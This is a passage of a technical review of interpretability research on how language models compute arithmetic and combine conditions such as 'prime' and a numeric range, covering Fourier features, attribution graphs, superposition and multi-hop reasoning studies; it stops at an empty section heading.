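Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described each token's support in terms of waves, like those that can encode remainders in a number's vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on additions of numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of test questions correctly.

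Zhou and colleagues decoded the vector after each layer as if it were the last, to follow the answer through the network. Between layers 20 and 30, the decoded answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. They then looked at how each layer's output changed the logits of the possible sums. Some layers raised the logits of numbers near the correct sum, 108. Others raised the logits of every number with the right remainder after division by a number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for instance, gave even numbers higher logits, and the attention output in layer 40 had strong waves with periods 5 and 10.

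Short waves rule out close neighbours and long waves rule out distant numbers. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 107 but gives 98 and 118 the same support as 108. Waves with periods 5 and 10 also give these three numbers equal support, because all three end in 8. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 favours 108 over 98 by less than 1% of the wave's height, so it has to be very strong or be combined with waves of intermediate length. In this example, the sum of the five largest waves was enough to give 108.

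The researchers also removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of different components. Performance did not drop when they removed the long waves from the attention layers or the short waves from the MLP layers. This suggests that the MLP layers mainly supply the approximate size and the attention layers the remainders. It also means the model may not need the preference for even numbers in layer 33, even though that preference is easy to see.

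Training on ordinary text seems to make this method available. A copy of the network trained on addition from scratch was less accurate and showed no such short waves, but it reached perfect accuracy when it started with a pretrained model's embeddings. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of waves in pretrained models they had not fine-tuned. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, because they found many other kinds of heuristic across the four arithmetic operations.

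Either description could apply to the prime query. Range neurons or long waves would add support for the numbers from 25 to 29, and remainder neurons or short waves would reduce support for multiples of 2, 3 and 5. The main difference is that addition requires picking out one remainder, such as "ends in 8", whereas finding a prime requires excluding several.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

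The closest studied parallel to the prime query is an addition problem in which one part of the network estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph for its answer, 95. To find out what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

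*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main paths in the graph. On the path for size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a second feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a third for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, the model detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9. This activates a feature for that pair of digits, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and then a feature for sums that end in 5.

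The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it is close enough to select the right answer. The nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next nearest is 85, which is 7 away. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same choice. Together the two paths give an exact answer, although one is imprecise and the other leaves ten possibilities below 100.

The researchers checked the graph by setting groups of features in the model itself to the negative of their original values. Suppressing a last-digit feature for either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the path for size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did the reverse. The two paths therefore work largely separately, as the additive account requires.

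The effects on the answer were less tidy. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which still had the right tens digit but ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. Suppressing the feature for the digit pair 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5.

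Before the output, both paths also contribute to a feature for sums that end in 95, and suppressing that feature spread the answers over a wider range. So the model adds some of the support at the logits and combines some of it earlier, in a shared feature.

The same features appear in text that does not look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Suppressing the 6 and 9 feature had little direct effect on the output, as most of its influence passed through the later features for the sum.

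A feature can also support a wrong answer. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, but they also help later features reach the correct answer, 27. Other components have to outweigh the support for 9, just as they have to outweigh the subject heads' support for "basketball".

Much of the computation remains unexplained. The researchers can't interpret the part of the MLP layers' output that the graph's features don't reproduce. Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, this one doesn't show how the model recognises that it should add, or how it selects the numbers to add in a case like the citation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are its successes. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, as taught in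 school, which doesn't match the graph.

The prime query differs from this addition in how the conditions arise. In "36+59", the model derives both "near 92" and "ends in 5" from the same two numbers, and the rules of addition guarantee that exactly one number satisfies them. In the prime query, the prompt gives both conditions in words, and the model must first turn the word "prime" into support for a particular set of numbers. The two conditions are also unrelated, so one number, several or none may satisfy both. The addition shows that a current type of model can combine an approximate size with an exact property to select a number, but not that a word like "prime" can supply the exact property.

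### Later tests of the heuristics account

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of feature in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's highest logits. They then scored how well this contribution distinguished sums with a certain property from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

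For each of the ten last digits, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron that scored above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. The neurons for tens digits were noisier, and they suggest that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum instead. This resembles how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the last digit and the approximate size separately, although the model and the method are different.

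The search also covered remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. It found one neuron for odd and even sums, one for multiples of 5, and almost nothing else. Scores for 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to chance. This makes sense for addition, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and multiples of 3 have no special role. But it means the neurons that help a model add would not help it reject 27. The remainder after division by 3 can be read from Llama 3 8B's embeddings, so the information is available at the input, but the model would need other components to use it for the prime query.

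This pattern supports a proposal in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that many heuristic neurons are parts of circuits that process one digit position at a time. A neuron that appears to detect results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 would be responding to the last digits 4 and 9, and one that appears to detect results from 200 to 290 would be responding mainly to the hundreds digit. The paper's own evidence is a small exploratory analysis, which it describes as preliminary. If the proposal is right, the neurons are more organized than Nikankin and colleagues' description implies, but the model would still add up their support.

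It is also unclear whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem is written differently. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines this for symbols, text and code. It notes that in earlier work, disabling arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact. Neurons this specialised might not respond at all to a prompt that asks for a prime "between 24 and 30" and contains no operator.

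### Can a sum enforce both conditions?

The main objection to the additive account is that strong support from one predicate can make up for a complete lack of support from the other. Suppose "prime" adds 6 to the logit of 29 but 11 to that of 7, because 7 is a more familiar prime. If the range adds 4 to 29 and nothing to 7, then 7 has the higher total, 11 to 10, although it is far outside the range. The same objection applies to summed attention scores.

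The model can avoid this mistake if the range predicate adds more than 5, which is 7's lead from the other predicate. Each predicate has to add more support than any lead that a number failing it could get elsewhere. In a small example from Chughtai and colleagues, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even and another 1 if it is a multiple of 3. For this to work, a constant bias of 1.5 has to favour "false". (The paper attaches the minus sign to "false", which would make "true" win every time.) A multiple of 6 gets 2 and passes, while 4 and 9 get 1 each and fail.

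With numbers this small, the softmax would give "true" a probability of only 62% for a multiple of 6 and 38% for 4. Multiplying all the values by 10 changes these to 99.3% and 0.7%. Training rewards a model for giving the correct token a high probability, which favors wider margins. Choosing among number tokens doesn't require the bias, because the choice depends on how the candidates' scores compare with each other.

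Margins are more reliable when many components contribute to them. Suppose each component that responds to the range favours 29 over 23 by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. If the margins are normally distributed, a single component favours the wrong number 37% of the time. A hundred independent components together have an average margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so they favour the wrong number about once in 2,300 prompts. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add up simple circuits partly for this reason, and partly because doing so takes fewer successive steps than one elaborate circuit.

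Real components are unlikely to be fully independent, however, and errors that they share don't cancel out. This matters most for 27 and 29. Both lie in the range, so only the support from "prime" can separate them. If the tens digit and the last digit contribute to that support separately, the same problem arises as with a single neuron that adds up digits: a model that gives 29 more support than 27 would also give 39, a multiple of 3, more support than 37. Adding more components of the same kind would only raise the probability of the wrong answer. At least some of the support for "prime" must therefore depend on both digits together.

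## Combining predicates inside the network before an answer is scored

If a model only adds up each predicate's support for a number, a strong enough "prime" signal can give 7 a higher score than 29, even though 7 is far outside the range. An MLP layer can prevent this by combining the predicates first and supporting a number only when both hold. A single neuron can do that, but it is less clear how many such neurons a model would need and whether trained models contain them.

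### One neuron as an "and"

Let *a* be 1 if the first predicate holds and *b* be 1 if the second one does, and let both be 0 otherwise. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the observation that one neuron with a bias of −1 then computes "*a* and *b*":

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

Llama and many other current models use gated units instead of plain neurons. A gated unit takes two signals, *a* and *b*, passes *a* through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by *b*. In a common version, the output is SiLU(*a*) × *b*, where SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

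| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* − 1 | Plain neuron | Gated unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 7 has a "prime" signal of twice the usual strength and no range signal. The plain neuron still fires, because it applies a threshold to the sum, and 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1. The gated unit stays at 0. A network of plain neurons can also output 0 here if an extra layer first caps each signal at 1, for instance with ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(*a* − 1).

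Gated units can wrongly respond when both predicates are false. If the model represents "false" as −1 instead of 0, a gated unit outputs 0.27 for two false predicates, more than a third of its output for two true ones.

A neuron can also combine more than two conditions. With a bias of −2, it fires only if "prime", "above 24" and "below 30" are all true, so the model doesn't have to combine the two bounds into a range first.

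### Combining the conditions or testing each number

The open query lists no numbers, so *a* and *b* could describe the request, with *a* equal to 1 if the prompt asks for a prime and *b* equal to 1 if the range is 24 to 30. A neuron at the colon that activates when both equal 1 can write 29's direction into the residual stream, retrieving a stored answer without testing any number.

Such a neuron serves only one combination of property and range. There are 4,950 ranges with whole-number endpoints from 0 to 99, so a model that handled 100 properties this way would need 495,000 neurons. The MLP layers of Llama 3 8B have about 459,000 in total. If each neuron covered several similar ranges, the model would need fewer, but it would get some answers wrong. A neuron for "prime" and "upper twenties" correctly produces 29 for "between 24 and 30", but it also produces 29 for "between 24 and 28",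 which contains no prime.

Alternatively, the model could use a separate neuron to test each candidate. The neuron for 29 would receive the signals "29 has the requested property" and "29 is in the range", and the neuron for 27 would receive the same two signals about 27. A hundred such neurons would cover 0 to 99 for any property and range, but earlier layers would have to supply 200 signals at the colon. This is much easier if the prompt lists the candidates after the question, because the same neuron can then test each number at its own position.

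### Many conjunctions in few neurons

The count of 495,000 assumes a separate neuron for each conjunction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues extended the idea from storing features to computing with them.

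In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer computes whether two particular features are both on by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both. Other features can also make these neurons fire, so the construction works only if few features are on at once.

For the prime query, suppose each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. If the features describe the request, two are on, "prime" and "24 to 30". If they describe the candidates from 0 to 99, 30 are on: 25 for the primes and five for the numbers in the range. The table gives the expected average output of the neurons that read a given pair of features.

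| Features of the pair that are on | 2 features on in total | 30 features on in total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 2.04 |
| One | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| Both | 1.00 | 3.80 |

With two features on, the average is close to an "and" of the two conditions. With 30 on, nearly every neuron fires and the average rises in almost equal steps of 0.86 and 0.90, so the layer is again adding up the two conditions.

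Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can make all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise conjunctions of *m* features readable to within an error ε, provided that only a small fixed number of features are on at once. If each feature has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*. If the features share dimensions, as they probably do in a language model, it grows roughly as √*m*/ε². We can infer little about networks of realistic size from these growth rates. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains the eighth power of log *m*, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

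Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask a harder question. They want one architecture that can compute any chosen list of *M* conjunctions when its parameters change, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. They prove that the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{M \log M}$$

and give an explicit construction that needs on the order of √*M* log *M*. Turned around, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, whereas they can store a number of features that grows exponentially with *n*. Hänni and colleagues' widths look too small beside this limit, but as Shi and colleagues explain, the two tasks differ. Computing all pairs is one fixed function, and the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to realise every possible list.

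For 10,000 neurons, *n*²/log *n* is about 11 million. The constant factor is unknown, but the 495,000 combinations of property and range probably don't exceed what a large model could hold. The theory is a poor match for the candidate tests. Adler and Shavit's construction has an extra factor that grows as *v*2^*v*, where *v* is the number of features that are on. This factor is 8 for two features and about 32 billion for 30. They also note that if a single layer could save even a modest share of its neurons without any limit on *v*, it would refute a well-known conjecture in complexity theory. But a model has room for 100 separate neurons for 100 candidates, or 1,000 for all of Llama 3's number tokens, so it doesn't need to share them.

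Hänni and colleagues show that even if linear probes perfectly separate the true and false cases of each of two predicates, there may be no MLP layer that can make their conjunction linearly separable. This can happen when the gap between the true and false cases is tiny compared with the variation within each group. So successful probes for "prime" and "in the range" would not guarantee that the next layer can combine them.

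### Whether training produces such neurons

A probe for the conjunction itself could mislead in the opposite direction. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all pairwise conjunctions readable, so a probe that finds "prime and in the range" in a model's vectors may be reading a by-product that no later layer uses. *Compressed Computation* (2025) supports this with a small network trained to compute all pairs. The readouts followed a similar pattern even when the first layer kept its random starting values and only the rest learned. Learned weights lowered the loss, but only by a constant factor.

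Whether ordinary training leads a network to share neurons seems to depend on details such as the loss function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which about two were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well.

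In the second network, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To check that the choice of neurons identified the input, the researchers moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons. The network's strongest output then switched to the second input in every pair they tested. The layout resembles Hänni and colleagues' construction, but the network computes only ReLUs of single inputs, not conjunctions. Language models train on a third kind of loss, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so it is hard to say which of the two networks they resemble more.

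Closer evidence for conjunctions comes from small networks that Adler and others later trained on lists of pairwise "and"s. According to Adler and Shavit, these networks developed one of the techniques in the pair's own construction, which sends the inputs of each conjunction to a set of neurons assigned to it, where different conjunctions' sets overlap.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for predicates in individual weights rather than whole neurons. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places with a short program that returns true or false. Some programs test whether a token is in a list, such as "200", "201" and "202". Others are conjunctions, such as "the previous token is a quotation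 mark and this one consists of letters".

To score a predicate *f*, they restored the weight only where *f* is true and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*∅ the loss without the weight, and *L_f* the loss with the weight restored where *f* holds. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and restoring it where *f* holds lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. They also restored the weight only where *f* is false, which should recover almost none of the added loss. A predicate passed if restoring the weight where it held recovered at least 75% of the added loss, restoring the weight where it was false recovered at most 25%, and it was true of no more than half of all positions.

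In a transformer trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights forced to zero, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed the test on fresh text. The figure was 9.6% in a similarly sparse model of simple stories, 1.5% in an ordinary dense model with the same architecture as the stories model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small pretrained model. Most language models are dense, so searching for one weight that matters only when a prime in a range is wanted would probably fail, even if the model computes that conjunction across many weights. The predicates also describe when a weight affects the output, which may not be a condition that the network tests.

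### Compiling a program for the prime query

A programmer can write a prime-in-range test directly into a transformer's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights from RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. An elementwise instruction, which computes a new value at each position, becomes an MLP layer. A select-aggregate instruction, which picks out positions by comparing values and averages something over them, becomes an attention head.

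For the prompt "prime between 24 and 30: 23 27 29 33", a program could work like this:

1. An MLP layer looks up whether the number at each position is prime.
2. Two attention heads copy the bounds, 24 and 30, to the position of every listed number.
3. An MLP layer compares the number with each bound.
4. Another MLP layer sets a value called "fits" to 1 if the number is prime, above 24 and below 30. This gives 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four numbers.
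5. An attention head at the end selects the position where "fits" is 1 and copies its number, 29.

Tracr does not allow a head to select positions by a combination of two conditions, so the program must first compute "fits" in an MLP layer. A head in a trained model could skip that step and add the scores for the two predicates, but this approach would have the weaknesses of a sum.

The open query needs even fewer steps. Tracr's MLP layers can act as lookup tables, so two heads could copy 24 and 30 to the colon, and a table could return 29 for that pair. The table would need an entry for each of the 4,950 pairs of bounds, and another 4,950 for each property besides primality that the prompt could name.

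None of this is evidence that training finds such a program. Lindner and colleagues call their compiled models "not necessarily realistic". The compiler reserves a separate set of dimensions for each variable and leaves out normalisation. When they used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unneeded variables and put less important ones into superposition, which made even a known program harder to recognise. One could also compile a program that stores the primes, one that uses a sieve, or one that wrongly accepts 27 because it checks only the last digit, so there is no reason to prefer one of these programs just because it can be built. Compiled models are more useful for checking research methods, because the correct explanation is known in advance.

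### An intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence from a trained language model comes from a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for its answer, "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut alongside this two-step path also contributes to the answer.

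The researchers tested the graph by changing features inside the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly intact, and the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

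"Austin" satisfies two conditions, being a capital and being in Texas, and the features that promote it receive input from both, which makes them close to a joint unit. The mistakes after each suppression are weaker evidence of such a unit, because a model that only added up support for capitals and for Texan places would make them too. They match the errors 23 and 27 in the prime query.

The Dallas prompt also requires sequential steps, because the model has to find Texas before it can look up the capital. In the prime query, "prime" and "24 to 30" do not depend on each other, so a model can process them in parallel. A joint unit can still only combine predicates that earlier layers have already computed.

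### Correct answers with no visible intermediate step

Other models often answer two-step questions without a detectable intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. They showed the model ten solved examples before each question. To look for the intermediate result, they applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors between layers and checked how highly the result's token ranked.

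In Llama 3 3B, some tasks showed a clear signal for the intermediate. When asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", the model tended to show a signal for "authentic" before "auténtico". In the film task, no signal for the director appeared before the year. Of the individual questions, 82% had either a strong signal for an intermediate or almost none. Whether a task showed such signals had little to do with how often the model solved it.

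The geometry of the embeddings best predicted the difference. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to an input's embedding brings it close to the answer's unembedding vector, and in those tasks the model tended to skip the intermediate (*r*² = 0.65 across tasks). The prime query doesn't look like this kind of task, because the smallest prime above 20 is 23 and the smallest above 24 is 29, and no constant shift gives both answers. If the pattern carries over, a model would be more likely to work through steps, or to have stored the answer for that range.

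However, the method can miss an intermediate result that has no token of its own. It can find "authentic", a word in the vocabulary, but a unit for "primes between 24 and 30" could be active without the method showing any recognisable word. Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results when they repeated the analysis with another decoding method and with interventions, but the intermediate in their tasks always has a name.

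They also measured how often models fail to combine two steps that they can do separately. Among questions where the model got both separate steps right, the share it got wrong in combination fell from 72% for Llama 3 1B to 39% for the 405B model, with no improvement between the 70B model and the instruction-tuned 405B model. The share was lower for models that write out their reasoning, at 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o. One of the hardest tasks for Llama 3 3B was taking the remainder after division by 20 and then doubling it. The model got both the separate steps and the combination right on fewer than ten of 1,000 questions. A model that can recognise primes and apply ranges may similarly fail when a prompt asks for both.

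### When the second step comes too late

The order of the layers may explain some of these failures. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. To see what a vector encodes, they copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity.

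In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Biran and colleagues could decode the intermediate person at the end of the song's title in 46% of the correctly answered questions, first at layer 9 on average. The final answer became decodable at the last token around layer 13 or 14. For questions the model got wrong although it had learned both facts, the intermediate person became decodable later, around layer 12. They suspected that by then the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second step.

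They tested this by rerunning the prompt with a vector from a later layer inserted at an earlier one, so the model could process it again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token. They counted a case as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so one fixed choice of layers could solve at most this share. Still, the model often had the facts it needed but not the layers to use them in the right order.

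*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests another obstacle. During training, a model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" with Hay as the output and "Hay was born in Showing" with Hay as the input. To answer a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model must use Hay in both roles, but the vector that makes it output "Hay" may not be the one that triggers what it knows about Hay. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why models often fail to combine facts they learned separately unless they write out the steps.

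*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same order of events in a model trained specially for two-step questions. After layer 5, the probability of the word for the second relation falls at that word's position, and the probability of the final answer rises. The experimental setting is small, and the pretrained models in the other studies are older than the strongest models of 2026, which may have closed part of the gap.

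A model may answer correctly without taking two steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without using the year or the Games. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training. The prime query would also be excluded, because texts about primes often list 23 and 29 as the primes in the twenties. A range of three-digit numbers would make such shortcuts less likely.

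### Proposing a number and then testing it

The same problems of order and format arise if the model first proposes a number and then checks it. At the colon, one group of layers would have to compute the range, the next would have to produce candidates such as 27 and 29, and later layers would have to detect that 27 is composite and lower its logit. If an early layer stores the fact that 27 is not prime, that layer has already run by the time 27 becomes a candidate. And if the middle layers represent 27 in the form that leads the model to output "27", a component that learned to recognize 27 from its input embedding may not respond.

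A further difficulty is that when there are several candidates, they share a single vector. If a component detects a multiple of 3 in the mixture of 27 and 29, the model still needs a way to reject 27 and keep 29. It could use one neuron per composite. The neuron for 27 would fire when 27 is a candidate and the prompt calls for a prime, and would then subtract 27's direction from the stream. Covering the composites below 100 takes 73 neurons, and since they respond to the form in which candidates appear, they also avoid the format problem. The result is hard to distinguish from a "prime" signal that lowers the logits of all composites, because the only difference is that these neurons act on a composite after it has become a candidate.

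The best evidence that models propose candidates comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet, and its first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line had to end with a word that both rhymed and made sense, so this task also has two conditions. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected features for the rhyme and features for the meaning to add their support for "rabbit" just before that word.

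Suppressing these features at the line break and activating features for "green" changed which word the model was likely to end on, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

The poem supports only the proposing half of the propose-and-test account. The model brought up two candidates that fit the rhyme and used one, but the graph doesn't show a component that checked "habit" against the meaning and rejected it. The model also wrote several words between the line break and the rhyme, each with a new pass through all the layers. To answer the prime query directly, a model has to propose and test within one pass. The transformer in *In-Context Algebra*, which also collected answers to eliminate, is a closer example, but it was trained only on algebra puzzles. No published study appears to show a general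 language model proposing a number and rejecting it in the same pass.

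## Choosing a token when several numbers fit, or none

"Name a prime between 88 and 98" has two correct answers, 89 and 97. A model should support both numbers however it combines the predicates, so something else has to determine which one it writes. "Name a prime between 114 and 126" has no correct answer, but the softmax still assigns the tokens probabilities that sum to 1, and the model will write one of them.

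### Two correct answers

If 89 and 97 get equal support from "prime" and from the range, that support cancels out when one compares them:

$$\frac{p(97)}{p(89)} = e^{\,b_{97}-b_{89}}$$

Here *b* again stands for everything else that affects a token's logit, such as how common the number is in text. If *b* is 1 higher for 97, then 97 gets 73% of the probability that the two share. Greedy decoding always answers 97, while sampling gives 89 about once for every three times it gives 97. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every difference between logits, raises the share of 97 to 88%.

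Requests for a random number show how large such preferences can be. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 lines of open models with up to 8 billion parameters for a random integer from 1 to *N*, with *N* between 5 and 100. Ansari calculated each number's probability from the model's token probabilities, including the probability of stopping after the number, rather than sampling answers. In all 15 usable pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version, the instruction-trained version spread probability less evenly across the numbers.

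The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with the numbers from 1 to 30. The base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability. The instruction-tuned model gave 17 a probability of 99.96% when its reply began with "Answer: ", making it roughly 70,000 times as probable as the average other number, a lead of about 11 logits. If 17 had the same lead in the query about primes between 24 and 30, the range predicate in an additive model would have to favor 29 over 17 by more than 11 logits for the model to prefer 29. This preference for 17 may be much weaker when the prompt doesn't ask for a random number, and Ansari did not test requests for primes.

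The favourite number depends on the model. For the range from 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, in 13 of 33 tuned conditions, followed by 73 in 6. Tuned models almost never chose the endpoints and mostly avoided multiples of 10, but neither tendency explains a choice between 89 and 97. They also seemed to prefer primes, but for *N* = 30 the only non-primes left in that comparison were 9, 21 and 27, so the models may instead have avoided multiples of 3.

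The sampling method matters less than these habits. In Ansari's tests, cutting off the least likely tokens, a common setting, typically moved only 3.5% of the probability. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), an earlier study that sampled answers, also found that preferences persist at very high temperatures. It reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo favours 47 and 57, the second of which is not prime (57 = 3 × 19).

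### Raising every answer and suppressing the ones already given

If a prompt asks for two primes between 88 and 98, the model has to avoid repeating its first answer. Yan and Jia (*Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, 2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this when listing three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. Llama produced such lists for 122 of 168 countries and 261 of 2,077 artists.

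They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix to see which answers' logits it raised or lowered. In the middle layers, attention mainly copies the subject, such as the country, to the last token. From the middle layers onward, the MLP layers raise the logits of all three answers, including any that the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention and MLP layers lower the logits of the answers already given. In the last few layers, both raise the answers' logits again, especially for those the model has not yet given.

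Two interventions support this account. In one, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers, then restored individual components to their normal activity. Restoring the most important components raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. In the other, they stopped the last token from attending to the earlier answers and measured how the MLP outputs changed. This showed that the MLP layers use the earlier answers both to suppress repetition and to promote the remaining answers. Writing "89" might therefore make a model more likely to produce 97 later.

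The attention heads that raised answers most often also tended to suppress them most often, so raising and suppressing may not be separate functions. The study used one prompt template per model and dataset. Reading a layer's output through the unembedding matrix is also less reliable in early layers.

This mechanism resembles the propose-and-test account, because the model first promotes too many candidates and then suppresses some of them. But the suppression depends on attention to tokens already in the text. If 27 is a candidate but hasn't been written, the model has no "27" to attend to and would need another way to reject it. The study also doesn't explain why one answer leads at the first step, when there is nothing to suppress.

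### Numbers as single tokens and as digits

The discussion so far assumes that each number is a single token. This is true of every number of up to three digits in newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *When Tokenization is secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 as models that write numbers one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* points out that the two kinds of model learn different tasks. A model with whole-number tokens must work out the entire answer in one pass, while a model that writes digits needs to work out only the next digit in each pass.

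Between 24 and 30, the first digit is always 2, so the model doesn't need to use primality until it chooses the second digit. A stored list of primes can then be very compact, because nine neurons, one for each first digit, could hold all the two-digit primes. The neuron for 2 would raise the logits of the digits 3 and 9, and the range would then rule out 3.

For "a prime between 48 and 58", the first digit matters more. The only number in the range that begins with 4 is 49, which is 7 × 7, while eight begin with 5, including 53, the only correct answer. A model that chose the first digit solely in proportion to how many numbers in the range begin with it would write 4 one time in nine, and could then no longer answer correctly. Between 88 and 98, either first digit allows a correct answer, 89 or 97, but the same rule would favour 97 because eight numbers in that range begin with 9 and only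 one begins with 8.

Digits also complicate the suppression of earlier answers. Yan and Jia measured the logits of each answer's first token, but the primes between 70 and 80 (71, 73 and 79) all start with the digit 7. If a model that writes one digit at a time lowered the logit of "7" after answering 71, it would also make 73 and 79 less likely. It would have to apply the suppression at the second digit instead.

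Tokenisation may also affect which remainders a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* trained transformers on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were readable from the model when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it kept most numbers whole, possibly because writing the last three digits of a sum means adding modulo 1,000.

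### Choosing a token to fit a later one

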